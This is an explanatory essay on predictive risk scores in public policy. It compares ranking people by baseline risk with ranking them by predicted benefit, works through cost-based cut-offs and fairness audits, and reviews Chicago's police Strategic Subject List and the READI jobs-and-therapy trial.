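Athey and colleagues estimated that a college that can remind only some students would do best to start with those who have an intermediate chance of filing and leave the least likely until last. They estimated that the obvious choice, starting with the least likely, would do very poorly. In one year of the experiment, reminding half of the students in their preferred order would have achieved about 75% of the benefit of reminding everyone. Some of the students with little chance of filing had probably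 left college, and the reminders had less effect on people who were no longer enrolled.

There is also a mathematical reason. The simplest successful model assumed that a reminder multiplies every student's odds of filing by the same factor. A factor of 1.6 raises a 50% chance of filing to 62%, but raises a 5% chance to only 8%.

That model still used predictions of who would file without a reminder. The researchers had also tried a much more flexible method that estimated effects directly from all the student records, but its estimates were so noisy that the simple model did better. Baseline risk was useful for estimating the effect of a reminder, even though it was the wrong quantity to rank students by.

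*Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (Sharma and Wilder, 2024) compares people's baseline risk with how much they benefited from treatment in five randomised trials. The trials tested grants to very poor households in India, job training, small school classes, acupuncture for headaches, and liquorice for sore throats after surgery. In most of them, people at higher risk seemed to benefit more on average, though the estimates were very uncertain. The job training trial showed no visible relationship between risk and benefit.

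Ranking people by risk tended to do better than choosing at random, but the difference was not clear in any trial. The trial of class sizes was the only one in which ranking people by predicted effect clearly beat ranking them by risk. The other trials had too few people, or too little information about each person, to show who would benefit.

The results changed when Sharma and Wilder simulated much better predictions by letting the ranking use outcomes that nobody would have in advance. Ranking by effect then did much better than ranking by risk in all five trials. It usually still did better when they deliberately biased the data or gave more weight to helping people at high risk. Where ranking by effect worked, officials would typically have had to value a gain to someone at the 75th percentile of risk at least 4.5 times as much as the same gain to someone at the 25th percentile before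 they should prefer ranking by risk. The simulation shows the most that better data could achieve, and no agency should expect to do as well.

Each study compared people who got one kind of help with people who went without it, not with people who faced surveillance or arrest instead, so this evidence does not cover the choice that A and B present.

### What baseline risk is still needed for

A defender of risk scores can reply that a programme can prevent more shootings if it serves people at higher risk. A perfect programme for the 500 people whom the Chicago model scored highest could have prevented up to 83 shootings during the 18-month test, compared with about one for 500 randomly chosen residents. Without some estimate of baseline risk, a city would give nearly all its programme places to people who were in little danger.

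I think this reply is right, and it is stronger for rare outcomes than for something like financial aid forms.

If a programme halved everyone's odds of being shot, someone with a 0.9% chance, the average in the model's test group, would drop to about 0.45%. Someone at 16.6%, the average for the top 500, would drop to about 9%, a gain nearly 17 times as large. With the financial aid forms, the students at the extremes had the least to gain. When the outcome is rare, hardly anyone's risk is high enough for the gain to shrink at the top of the list, so ranking by risk comes close to ranking by effect, provided the programme works about equally well for everyone.

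That proviso can fail, as it does for A and B, and it is hard to check when outcomes are rare. The five trials measured things like income, pain and test scores, for which every participant supplies useful information, and most of them still didn't show who would benefit. Finding that out would be even harder in a trial where only a few participants in every hundred are shot. A city may have to draw up a shortlist using baseline risk and then choose from it another way, such as by relying on the knowledge of outreach workers, who referred some of the men in Chicago's READI programme.

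There is also a moral case for using baseline risk. Officials may want to help the people in the most danger, even if others would benefit slightly more. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* accepts this as a legitimate reason, as long as officials state it openly.

Both arguments support offering help to people with high scores, but neither supports enforcement against them. With a 20% baseline risk, a response can prevent at most 20 shootings among 100 people. The harm it can do isn't limited in the same way, because it could also leave any of the other 80 people worse off, and they would have been fine if left alone.

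## How the response changes the cost of a mistake

Leon, another hypothetical resident of Daniel's city, has a 17% chance of seriously assaulting someone in the next year if nobody acts. The city could offer him a mentor or put him under surveillance. Either would probably be unnecessary, because 83 of every 100 people like Leon wouldn't seriously assault anyone that year even if the city did nothing. But a year of unnecessary surveillance may do a lot of harm, whereas an unnecessary mentor does little.

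The city can build this difference into its cut-off. Call the person's risk $p$, the cost of a false positive $C_{FP}$ and the cost of a false negative $C_{FN}$. Acting is a mistake if the person would not have had the outcome, which has a probability of $1 - p$, so the average cost of acting is $(1 - p) \times C_{FP}$. Doing nothing is a mistake if he would have had it, so its average cost is $p \times C_{FN}$. Acting is cheaper when the first number is smaller than the second, which rearranges to:

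$$p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP} + C_{FN}}$$

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a more general form of this rule. The cut-off depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so doubling both doesn't change it. The table applies the rule to Leon, with made-up costs.

| Response | False positive costs | False negative costs | Cut-off | Average cost of acting on Leon | Average cost of doing nothing |
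|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentoring | 1 | 19 | 5% | 0.83 | 3.23 |
| Surveillance | 10 | 10 | 50% | 8.30 | 1.70 |

At 17%, Leon is above the cut-off for mentoring and far below the one for surveillance, so the city should offer him a mentor and not surveil him.

At a cut-off of 5%, the city will offer mentors to some people who are 95% likely never to need one. This is reasonable. In Elkan's example, a bank sensibly refuses a large credit card transaction even though it is probably legitimate. But the rule needs accurate probabilities. A model that ranks people correctly but overestimates everyone's risk will put too many of them over both cut-offs.

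The costs in the table come from comparing acting with not acting. Suppose an assault costs 40, and mentoring and surveillance would each prevent half of all assaults, saving an average of 20 for each person who would otherwise commit one. Mentoring costs 1 per person, so failing to mentor someone who would commit an assault forgoes a net saving of 19. Surveillance costs 10 per person, including the harm to the person watched, so failing to watch the same person forgoes only 10.

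For someone with a 60% risk, which is above both cut-offs, either response is better than doing nothing. Mentoring is the better choice because it works equally well and costs 9 less. If surveillance prevented 90% of assaults, its cut-off would fall to 28%, but it would be better than mentoring only for people with a risk above 56%. To compare the responses, the city has to measure all the costs from the same starting point, as Elkan insists, so it can't count only officers' hours for one response and the effect on Leon's life for the other.

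### Which mistakes a fairness test counts

Analysts who check whether a score treats groups fairly also have to decide which mistakes to count. *Aequitas* (Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues, 2018) presents a free software toolkit for such checks. Data scientists and policymakers who tried it both complained that it offered too many measures and no guidance on choosing between them, so the team drew up a decision diagram called the "Fairness Tree". One question in the diagram is whether the response will help people or hurt them.

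If the response is punitive, the user compares false positives across groups, because these are the people the agency punishes by mistake. If it is assistive, the user compares false negatives, the people who needed help and didn't get it. *Bring Your Own Prompts* (2024) applies the same rule to audits of language models.

Each kind of error has two rates, which differ in what the analyst divides by. Suppose the city scores 1,000 people in each of two districts, takes no action for a year, and then learns who committed an assault.

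| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, committed an assault | 40 | 45 |
| Flagged, did not (false positives) | 40 | 45 |
| Not flagged, committed an assault (false negatives) | 160 | 55 |
| Not flagged, did not | 760 | 855 |
| **False positive rate:** share flagged among those who did not | 5% | 5% |
| **False discovery rate:** share of flagged people who did not | 50% | 50% |
| **False negative rate:** share missed among those who did | 80% | 55% |
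| **False omission rate:** share of unflagged people who did | 17% | 6% |

Users of *Aequitas* can set how far apart two groups' rates may be. Under the common "80% rule", one group's rate divided by the other's must be between 0.8 and 1.25. This score passes both tests for a punitive response exactly and fails both tests for an assistive one. If flagged people get a mentor, someone in the South who is heading for an assault has a 45% chance of getting one, compared with 20% for a similar person in the North.

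The city could lower the cut-off in the North to reach more people there, but it would then flag more northerners who would not have assaulted anyone, and the false positive rates would no longer match. Researchers proved in the 2010s that if the outcome is more common in one group than in another, an imperfect score cannot have equal false positive, false negative and false discovery rates in both.

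The best-known dispute of this kind concerns COMPAS, a reoffending score used in American courts. *Determining Fairness Goals when Designing AI Systems* (Ghani, Rodolfa and Cheng, 2023) covers it in a workshop on the Fairness Tree. Journalists at ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants high-risk about twice as often as white ones. Its maker replied that the share of high-risk ratings that were wrong, called the false discovery rate, was about the same for both groups. Knowing whether the response helps or hurts people doesn't settle this argument, because both sides were counting false positives.

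*An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) quantifies the conflict. For a yes-or-no outcome, the total unfairness that must appear in one measure or another equals the score's mean squared error multiplied by how unevenly the groups are spread between people who have the outcome and people who don't. A more accurate score therefore lowers the total.

Changing the response can also change the result of a fairness test by moving the cut-off. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) points out that a model may look more or less fair at a different cut-off even though every score stays the same. Analysts who audit the city's score at the 5% cut-off for mentoring therefore learn little about whether it would be fair at the 50% cut-off for surveillance.

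*Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) argues that if a fact predicts crime only because of structural injustice, that is a reason for caution in using it to punish and an extra reason to use it to help. Suppose Leon's score is high partly because he grew up in a district that the city neglected for decades. The neglect makes surveillance harder to justify and strengthens his claim to a mentor. By contrast, a blood alcohol test's value as evidence doesn't depend on any injustice, so the test can justify a penalty or an offer of counselling equally well.

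### When there are fewer places than people

So far the city has been able to act on everyone above its cut-off, but most programmes can't. If the city has 150 mentors, it will usually rank people by score and take the top 150, so the 150th person's score becomes the cut-off.

*Predictive Fairness to Reduce Misdemeanor Recidivism Through Social Service Interventions* (Rodolfa, Higuera Mendieta and colleagues, 2020) describes how the Los Angeles City Attorney's Office wanted to prepare social service plans for people likely to come back on a new minor charge, so that prosecutors would have an alternative to the usual sentence ready. Staff could probably prepare about 150 plans. The researchers ranked 415,614 people who had more than one past case or jail booking by their chance of a new case or booking within six months. Of the top 150, 109 (73%) came back, compared with 4.4% of everyone ranked.

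The list of 150 people missed 18,265 of the 18,374 who came back, and a perfect list of the same length would have missed 18,224. At this scale, the two usual tests for an assistive response are not much use. The false negative rate is over 99%, and it will be close to 100% for every group. The false omission rate is 4.40%, almost the same as the 4.42% of all ranked people who came back, so comparing it across groups mostly shows which groups come back more often.

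Saleiro and colleagues compared false omission rates by race for a list of 150 people in an unnamed large American city. They reported rates of 5.6% for African Americans and 3.5% for white people as a sign of bias. Two years later Rodolfa and colleagues, a team with some of the same members, wrote that the measure was not meaningful for such a small programme.

They used recall instead, which is the share the programme reaches among people who will have the outcome. Recall is 1 minus the false negative rate, but it makes differences easier to see when places are few. In Los Angeles, recall was 0.66% for white people and 0.81% for the group with the highest figure, so people in that group who were going to come back were 23% more likely to get a place than white people who were going to come back. The corresponding false negative rates, 99.34% and 99.19%, look almost identical.

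Hispanic people had noticeably lower recall than Black or white people. The researchers corrected this by giving each group its own cut-off, a method whose legality in the United States is disputed. With 150 places, equalising recall lowered the share of those chosen who came back from 72.7% to 70.7%, a difference of about three people. The office could instead have kept everyone on the original list and expanded it to 218 people. Another option was to give higher recall to groups whose members came back more often, to narrow the gap between groups over time.

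*Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2020) repeated the exercise for mental health outreach, housing inspections, school dropout and crowdfunding for classroom supplies. Before correction, the gaps in recall ranged from 50% to 250%. Separate cut-offs greatly reduced these gaps and changed the lists' precision by less than one percentage point.

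*Operationalizing Fairness* (2026) reports much worse results under a stricter fairness requirement. With capacity to act on a quarter of the people scored, a method that enforced equal false positive and equal false negative rates across groups reached about 25% of those at risk, no better than choosing people at random. This is compatible with the finding of Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, who equalised only recall and kept the ranking within each group. *Operationalizing Fairness* also calls the methods it tested heuristic, so better versions might lose less. *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (2026) shows mathematically that some definitions of fairness put no limit on how much benefit a programme can lose, while a variant of equal recall keeps the loss bounded.

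A shortage of places also makes false positives more harmful. Assigning a mentor to someone who doesn't need one costs the city 1 when mentors are plentiful. When they are scarce, it also deprives the next person on the list of whatever they would have gained.

When the response is coercive, having too many places is more dangerous than having too few. Suppose the police have enough officers to watch 500 people, but only 40 are above the 50% cut-off. If they fill the list anyway, they will watch 460 people whom they should have left alone. Among the 500 people whom the Chicago model scored highest, the average risk was only 16.6%, and this was the risk of being shot, not of shooting someone.

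### Help that carries a burden

The Fairness Tree is difficult to apply to housing inspections because they can correctly be described as either assistive or punitive, and the two descriptions lead to opposite branches. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani treated inspections in San Jose as assistive because they protect tenants from dangerous buildings. Saleiro and colleagues had used housing inspections as their example of a punitive response because the landlord may have to pay fines and repair costs.

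A flag meant to help someone can also harm them. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) examines software that colleges buy to flag students who may drop out. It describes a fictional but typical 19-year-old student, the first in her family to attend college, whom the software flags largely because of her postal code, funding and family background. She is managing well. To her, the flag looks like the college's judgement that she doesn't belong, and it takes up one of her adviser's scarce appointments. The same software misses a struggling international student because past international students usually finished. Since advising is assistive, an auditor following the tree would look at the second student's case rather than hers.

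(Anyone comparing error rates between studies should check what "positive" means. McConvey and colleagues use it for a student predicted to succeed, so their false positive is the struggling student whom nobody contacts.)

Using 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario, McConvey and colleagues tested six ways of adjusting scores without changing the underlying model, since colleges that buy such software usually can't change it. The adjustments moved errors between groups without consistently reducing the gaps. Two of them favoured groups that were already doing well, because they used a group's size to decide whether it was disadvantaged. The researchers call it "fairness theatre" when the measures on a college's dashboard converge while the errors affecting students stay the same or get worse.

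Burdens like these also change the cut-off. Suppose Leon's mentor has to report missed meetings to a probation officer, and this adds 5 to the cost of mentoring anyone. The cost of a false positive rises from 1 to 6. The gain from mentoring someone who would otherwise commit an assault falls from 19 to 14, because he bears the extra burden too. The new cut-off is 6 / (6 + 14), or 30%, so Leon no longer qualifies, even though his score is the same.

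In Los Angeles, Rodolfa and colleagues thought the risk of stigma was limited because staff would use a plan only if the person came back on a new case, and nobody would contact people to tell them about the flag. But the plans could include conditional plea agreements, which are milder than an ordinary sentence though they still bind the defendant. The researchers chose recall because they assumed the programme helps people, an assumption they say needs regular testing.

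When a response both helps and burdens people, an auditor has to check for people wrongly flagged and people wrongly missed. Saleiro and colleagues did this for a police department that flagged officers as likely to have a harmful encounter with the public, then offered them training, counselling or other programmes. They compared false discovery and false omission rates and found that the model wrongly flagged divorced officers, and to a lesser extent African American officers, more often than others.

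The tree's designers know it is incomplete. Participants in the 2023 workshop could label a response "both", and Ghani and colleagues told them the tree was a starting point for discussion and not "the answer". In *What is the Fairness Tree?*, Cheng advises users of an interactive version who can't choose a branch to follow each in turn and pick the measure they prefer. That may help a group of officials find out what they care about, but when the response is a mentor who reports to probation, either measure alone would leave out people who were harmed.

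Two recent theory papers also question whether counting errors is enough. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) observes that people who use the usual error rates implicitly assume that a flag does the same good or harm to people who would have had the outcome as to people who would not. In *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, Penn and Patty (2026) object that such rates don't show whose errors matter or how much harm each error does.

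In Penn and Patty's model, an institution chooses the size of the penalty or reward along with the score, and people decide how to behave based on the consequences of being flagged. The institution can first equalise the error rates between groups, partly by randomising some decisions, and then adjust the penalties until both groups behave alike. This removes the usual conflict between fairness tests, but two people with the same flag may face different penalties because they belong to different groups. The model suits things like tax compliance better than the risk of being shot, because people respond to incentives when paying taxes but don't choose to be shot.

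### Counting errors for each response

Saleiro and colleagues designed the tree for someone who has settled the main policy options at the start of a project, but often nobody has settled them by then. Rodolfa and colleagues acknowledged that the wrong agency could misuse their Los Angeles score, and said they had worked with the organisations involved to prevent this. If an officer chooses between a mentor and surveillance after seeing the flag, an audit of the flags alone can miss most of the unfairness.

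Suppose officers in the two districts respond to the flags from the earlier table like this, and that within each district their choices have nothing to do with who was really going to commit an assault:

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 90 |
| Put under surveillance | 60 | 30 |
| Offered a mentor | 20 | 60 |
| Share under surveillance among those who would not commit an assault | 3.8% | 1.7% |
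| Share offered a mentor among those who would | 5% | 30% |

The score still passes the test of having equal false positive rates in both districts. But in the North, a harmless person is more than twice as likely to end up under surveillance, and a person who would go on to commit an assault is one-sixth as likely to get a mentor, as in the South. These differences come from the officers' choices, and an auditor can see them only by calculating the false positive rate for surveillance and recall for mentoring separately. An offer that carries a penalty for refusal belongs with surveillance, or in its own category, whatever the programme calls it.

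The officers' choices will also affect the records used to produce the next score. *A Causal Framework to Measure and Mitigate Non-binary Treatment Discrimination* (2025) addresses this problem for cases with more than two possible treatments. It proposes estimating each person's risk as an average over a chosen mix of treatments, so that the estimate doesn't depend on which treatment that person received. This makes comparisons between people fairer, but averaging a person's risk over mentoring and surveillance can't help an officer choose between the two.

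An agency that acts on a flag to prevent the predicted outcome can't count its errors directly. It has to estimate error rates from a trial or from similar people who received no response, though it can still count how many people in each group received each response. Los Angeles could count its errors because its plans took effect only after a person had come back, and by then the outcome had already happened.

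## Chicago: one police list, several responses, and a job programme

Between 2012 and 2019, Chicago police scored people for their risk of involvement in shootings but never settled on one response to a high score. For part of that time, a job programme there used similar predictions to choose men for paid work and therapy.

### A list of likely victims

The police developed their scores with researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology and called the result the Strategic Subject List. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood evaluated the 2013 pilot for RAND, an American research organisation, in *Predictions put into practice* (2016).

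Version 1 estimated a person's risk of becoming a homicide victim from only two counts. The first was the number of people arrested with him who later became homicide victims. The second was the number of later victims one step further away, who had been arrested with someone who had also been arrested with him. The model used data from the previous five years, gave recent links more weight, and raised its estimate more steeply with each extra link. For some people with many links, it produced odds thousands of times those of the general public. The researchers put this down largely to the shape of the curve they had fitted and capped the figure at "500+".

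If police once arrested Daniel with a friend who was later killed, Daniel would have one direct link to a homicide victim. His score did not depend on whether he had ever hurt anyone.

The plan was to list the 20 highest-scoring people in each police district, plus everyone who scored 500 or more. A central police unit then changed some of the names, partly based on its own intelligence. In March 2013 the department sent its district commanders a list of 426 "persons of interest", a phrase police use more often for suspects than for likely victims.

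### What the commanders did

Headquarters left the response to the district commanders. It suggested using the department's existing gang-violence programmes where possible but gave no specific guidance on what to do about a person on the list.

Saunders and colleagues interviewed commanders or their deputies in all 22 districts. They also observed 48 presentations at COMPSTAT meetings, where commanders answer to their superiors for crime in their areas. In more than two-thirds of the presentations, nobody mentioned the list, which named people the model had identified as likely to be killed. When senior officers did give advice, some of it was to find ways of detaining listed people for longer and to stop arresting them for minor offences, after which they went straight home.

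Most commanders simply told their officers to make contact with people on the list. In seven districts, officers visited listed people's homes or other usual places on some kind of schedule. In ten, officers were to approach listed people they happened to notice, especially those acting suspiciously. The other five districts did some of both.

In one district, the commander or a deputy visited listed people or their families, together with someone from a non-profit that coordinates services for former offenders, and told them that the listed person was at heightened risk of being killed. These visits were the pilot's only formal offer of help. They covered fewer than 5% of the people on the list, and the researchers could not find out whether any of those people received a service. Saunders and colleagues questioned whether the pilot was a prevention strategy.

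### What happened to the people on the list

The police would not choose people for the list at random, so the researchers had to construct a comparison group. This was possible because many people with high scores had been left off the list. Some lived in districts with more than enough high scorers, and the central unit had passed over others.

The researchers started with 17,754 people who had at least one link to a homicide victim but were not on the list. They weighted these people so that the group resembled the listed people in age, race, arrest history, past contact with police and links to victims. After weighting, the group was about as informative as 273 people. Its average risk score was still lower than that of the listed people (209 against 269), so they adjusted for the difference statistically.

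| Outcome within a year | Odds for listed people, relative to the comparison group | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Homicide victim | 1.04 | 0.96 |
| Shooting victim | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Arrested for a homicide | 1.57 | 0.33 |
| Arrested for a shooting | 2.88 | 0.01 |
| Arrested for anything | 1.22 | 0.18 |
| Named on at least one police contact card | 1.48 | 0.007 |

(The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if being on the list made no difference.)

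The pilot had no detectable effect on whether listed people became victims, but there were too few victims to rule out a large effect. Given the standard error, the pilot's effect on the odds of becoming a shooting victim could be anything from a 63% fall to a 75% rise.

Contact with police went up. Officers fill in a contact card when they stop or speak to someone, and over the year they averaged 8.6 cards per listed person. Some of the difference between the groups may come from officers recording more of their encounters with people they knew were on the list.

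Listed people had 2.88 times the odds of arrest for a shooting compared with the matched group, but this result is only suggestive. It rests on nine arrests among listed people and five in the matched group, and the standard error gives a 95% range of roughly 1.2 to 6.7. The researchers also tested five measures of gun violence, and a simple correction for that would raise the p-value to about 0.07.

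The police's explanation to the researchers was that, after a shooting, they looked at the people on the list as possible suspects. The data are consistent with this. Extra contact with police did not account for the extra shooting arrests, which fits detectives consulting the list after a shooting better than patrol officers catching people in the act.

Another possibility is that being on the list made people more violent. Saunders and colleagues found little sign of that, although the date of the shooting was missing for four of the nine arrests. The central unit may also have added people whom police already suspected of violence. The researchers matched people on recorded facts and could not see those suspicions, so choosing people this way could produce the same result even if the list had no effect.

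If the police explanation is right, the list may have helped to solve some shootings, which Saunders and colleagues count as a possible gain for justice. It would also mean that police had come to use a score for the risk of being killed to find suspects. The model did not separate what the researchers call "high-risk" people, whose associates or habits put them in danger, from "high-threat" people, who were violent themselves. This caused problems in the field because the two groups presumably need different responses. The researchers suspect that some commanders were reluctant to act without orders because the people on their lists were first identified as potential victims.

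The pilot could not have changed the city's homicide total much. Chicago had 405 homicides in the year after the list came out, and only three of the victims were on it. Homicides fell, but they had started falling months before that.

### From 426 names to 400,000

The police kept the scores but changed almost everything about them. The later versions, described in the City of Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020), estimated a person's chance of becoming a "party to violence" (a victim or an offender in a shooting) within 18 months. Tom and Ray got the same score because this label combines victims and offenders.

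By version 5, the model no longer used links to homicide victims. It used a person's age at latest arrest, number of times shot or seriously assaulted, arrests for violence, weapons and drugs, recent trend in criminal activity, and any gang affiliation recorded by police. Version 6, called the Crime and Victimization Risk Model, dropped drug arrests and gang affiliation and sorted people into tiers. According to the Illinois Institute of Technology, 29% of the 400 people ranked highest by a later version were involved in gun violence within 18 months.

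Everyone police had arrested in the previous four years now had a score, whether or not the arrest was for violence. In July 2018 that was 399,412 people. All police personnel could look up the scores on an internal dashboard.

The police attached scores to the identification numbers they gave people on arrest, so victims who had never been arrested had no score. A driver arrested for speeding could have appeared in the system, but Tom, who has survived two attempts on his life and has no arrests, would not have.

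The scores went to several programmes at once:

| Use | Part the score played | What the programme did |
|---|---|---|
| Custom Notification Program | One of several factors in choosing whom to refer | Identified people at risk and connected them with social services |
| Targeted Repeat-Offender Apprehension and Prosecution | One of ten possible criteria for eligibility | Worked with prosecutors to detain, convict and imprison repeat offenders |
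| Gang Violence Reduction Strategy | One of four "technical components" | Gathered intelligence and ran operations against gang members and their associates |
| Arrest reports, from March 2015 | Officers mentioned it in the written account | Showed the score to anyone with access to the report |

Many people in the department did not know this. A bureau chief and several district commanders told the Office of Inspector General that the models were meant only for the notification programme, but the department's written orders also described the other uses. The only training material for commanders dated from version 3, and two commanders knew of no formal training.

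One commander estimated that about 95% of people with a score were gang members or associates, and an intelligence officer believed they were all gang members. In the department's data, 16% were confirmed members. An officer with either belief would probably have read the score as a measure of how dangerous a person was and treated people accordingly, including the hundreds of thousands with no confirmed gang membership.

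Senior technical staff also told the inspectors, incorrectly, that no outside agency could see the scores. The county sheriff's office had received them since 2015 under a data-sharing agreement. It used them for anti-violence work in the city and for a voluntary programme that taught people in custody to manage anger and resolve conflicts. The mayor's office received daily emails about shootings that sometimes said whether the victim or offender had a score. Prosecutors sometimes received records that included a defendant's score, which might have been high partly because somebody had shot him. Staff at the outside agencies said nobody had given them guidelines on using the scores.

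### From a notification to a harsher charge

The notification programme is the hardest of these uses to classify. Its stated purpose was to connect people at risk with social services, but the Office of Inspector General found that under police Special Order S10-05, a person notified because of his score could face harsher charging decisions if police arrested him again.

Suppose the police visit Daniel because of his score and tell him about a job scheme. Six months later they arrest him and his neighbour, whom they have never visited, over the same street fight. Daniel may now face a more serious charge than his neighbour for the same conduct, because police once judged him to be at risk and came to offer him help.

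The visit itself exposed Daniel to the harsher charge, so he would have been exposed even if he had accepted everything the visitors suggested. He also could not decline the notification. This differs from penalising someone for refusing an offer.

The scores counted arrests that never led to a conviction, so a man whom the courts had cleared each time could have a high score, then receive a notification, and then face a harsher charge. The inspectors described this as effectively punishing people for crimes of which no court had convicted them, though they did not say how many people it happened to. A defender of the order could say that Daniel had fair warning, and that a warning means little if the next arrest is handled like any other. That argument is much weaker for someone selected by these scores than for a man with a record of violence. Courts can at least review a charge, but Saunders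 and colleagues noted in 2016 that no judge had reviewed the use of predictions to select people for extra police scrutiny.

The police shut down the scoring programme on 1 November 2019, a month after the federal grant period ended. They had received $3.8 million in grants, but had no plan for running the models without the institute and had not obtained the algorithm from it. They also did not update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019, so a man could keep the same score for more than two years whatever he did or suffered.

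When RAND published its study of version 1, the police announced that they were already using version 5. Nobody had evaluated versions 2 to 5. The finding about shooting arrests therefore concerns the 426 people chosen by version 1, and no comparable study exists of the nearly 400,000 people who had scores later.

The notification programme continued after the police stopped using the models, and people they referred to it in other ways could still face harsher charges. The Office of Inspector General advised any department building such a tool to treat arrests that led to a conviction differently from those that did not, and to consider whether a score indicates a likely victim, a likely offender or both before choosing a response.

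### Jobs and therapy for men at high risk

The algorithm for READI Chicago (the Rapid Employment and Development Initiative) also combined victims and arrestees. It estimated a man's chance of being either a victim of gun violence or arrested for it within the next 18 months. Combining the two did less harm here than in the police scores, because every man selected was offered the same job programme and could turn it down. Heller and colleagues later built on this work to predict who would be shot.

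Bhatt and colleagues describe a programme that offered each participant up to 18 months of work, about 30 hours a week, starting at $11 an hour, in jobs such as cleaning parks or packing meals for food pantries. On three mornings a week, the men attended group sessions based on cognitive behavioural therapy, where they practised noticing the thoughts that lead to fights and responding to them differently. They had to attend to keep the job, so the wage was partly an incentive to come to the sessions. Outreach workers helped with identity papers, housing and court dates, and sometimes negotiated truces between participants from rival groups. The programme cost about $52,000 per participant.

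The algorithm picked some candidates for the programme from police records, outreach workers nominated others they knew, and a third group was leaving jail or on parole. Between August 2017 and March 2020, the researchers randomly assigned 2,456 men either to be offered a place or to join a control group, whose members were free to look for help elsewhere.

The men identified through each of the three routes were in extreme danger. The control group had 11 shooting or homicide victimisations per 100 men over 20 months, 52 times the citywide rate.

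Of the men offered a place, 55% attended at least one day, about the same share as in programmes for teenage boys still in school. Take-up was 78% among men referred by outreach workers, 60% among those leaving custody and 37% among those picked by the algorithm. Staff often could not find the men in this last group. Some of those they did find had already got a job or moved away, or did not trust the people offering help.

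The researchers committed in advance to one main outcome, an index that averages three measures of serious violence. The table shows the effect of taking part, compared with similar men in the control group who would have joined if offered a place. The p-values for the separate measures and for the outreach group are corrected for the number of tests.

| Outcome over 20 months | All participants | Referred by outreach workers |
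|---|---|---|
| Index of serious violence | Down 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.26) | Down 0.13 standard deviations (p = 0.03) |
| Arrests for shootings and homicides | Down 65% (p = 0.13) | Down 79% (p = 0.03) |
| Shooting and homicide victimisations | Down 12% (p = 0.8) | Down 43% (p = 0.08) |
| Arrests for other serious violence | Up 11% (p = 0.7) | Slightly down, very uncertain |

The trial found no significant effect on the main outcome. The 65% fall in shooting and homicide arrests amounts to 2.2 fewer arrests for every 100 participants, or around 15 among the roughly 675 men who took part. Without correction for multiple tests, the p-value for this fall is 0.05.

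The fall does not seem to come merely from keeping men busy at work, since it happened mostly at weekends.

Bhatt and colleagues also estimated the savings to society from reduced crime and injury at between $182,000 and $916,000 per participant, or 4 to 18 times what READI cost, with a p-value of about 0.03. This was a single analysis planned in advance, so it needed no correction for multiple tests. The result is stronger than the one for the index because shootings and homicides cost society so much more than other crimes that they dominate the total. The savings estimate therefore depends on the fall in shootings being real.

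### Why outreach referrals did better

The trial's most encouraging results were for men referred by outreach workers. The researchers had planned to compare the referral routes, and the effects differed by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.03). However, the fall in victimisation among the outreach workers' referrals was not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level after correction. No effect among the algorithm's referrals was significant either, but so few of them joined that the estimates are too imprecise to show that the programme failed them.

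Outreach workers evidently knew things that police records did not contain. The algorithm estimated that the men they referred had a 9% chance of involvement in gun violence, compared with 14% for the men it picked itself. Yet in the control group, the referred men were involved about as often as the men the algorithm picked.

The workers also screened out men they thought were not ready, such as those still intent on revenge. The data only partly support the idea that they picked the men the programme could help most. Violence fell among outreach referrals whose predicted risk was above the trial median, but hardly at all among the rest, who made up three-quarters of the workers' referrals.

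Based on an analysis they call exploratory, Bhatt and colleagues suggest that people and the algorithm may work better together than either does alone. An agency might ask outreach workers for names and use the score to choose among them. The researchers could not rule out that the lower-risk men in the control group had found other help through outreach workers who already knew them, which would have hidden a real benefit.

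### Later work on READI

Grewal, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Might READI Chicago Work to Reduce Gun Violence?*, interviewed 99 current and former participants in 2022 to find out how the programme might change behaviour. Nearly all had experienced violence themselves, in their families or in their neighbourhoods, and many said they had become numb to it. Their accounts suggest how the same person can become likely both to suffer violence and to commit it. One man linked his own abuse of a partner to having watched his father beat his mother every day. Another described how his gang had provided for him after somebody killed his mother.

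The interviews are less useful for explaining the trial's results. The researchers found many of the men through outreach workers and other participants, so those who had dropped out early or disliked the programme were probably harder to reach. Seven of the 106 interviews were with men who had not attended READI. A bigger problem is that 78 were with people from North Lawndale. Bhatt and colleagues found larger falls in serious violence at the other two sites, while the estimate for North Lawndale pointed to an increase.

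The job was meant partly to replace illegal income with a steady wage. In *Employment and Earnings of Men at High Risk of Gun Violence*, Kapustin, Bhatt and colleagues (2024) surveyed men in Chicago at extreme risk and found that non-criminal work was already common among them. Two-thirds did only one kind of work, criminal or non-criminal. A READI job could not replace illegal income for men who did no criminal work, so if it helped them, it must have done so in some other way.

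The trial's first results cover only the 20 months after each man was assigned, when most participants could still be in the programme. CPRC (2025), a population research centre at Columbia University, announced a seminar that Heller gave in December 2025 on results at 40 months. The new work adds hospital records as a measure of violence that doesn't depend on arrests.

### Why the two programmes are hard to compare

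These results do not show that the job programme worked where the police list had failed, because READI was not a response to the same list. Version 1 of the list selected 426 people in 2013 by their links to homicide victims. READI began four years later, took only some of its men from an algorithm, and trained that algorithm on a different label. It also spent about $52,000 on each participant, while most people on the police list got at most a visit.

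The two programmes also overlapped. The police scored everyone they had recently arrested, and the men in the READI trial averaged more than 17 arrests each, so many of them must have had a police score, in both the control group and the group offered jobs. The trial therefore measured the effect of adding a job offer to whatever the police were already doing, and it does not show what would happen if the policing stopped.

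Both evaluations measure arrests for shootings, but these arrests mean different things in each. Police may have arrested more listed people because they used the list to look for suspects, so a rise in arrests need not mean a rise in shootings. In the READI trial, Bhatt and colleagues assume that a participant who shot someone was as likely to be arrested as a man in the control group who did the same. That seems reasonable, since the programme gave detectives no reason to treat the two men differently.

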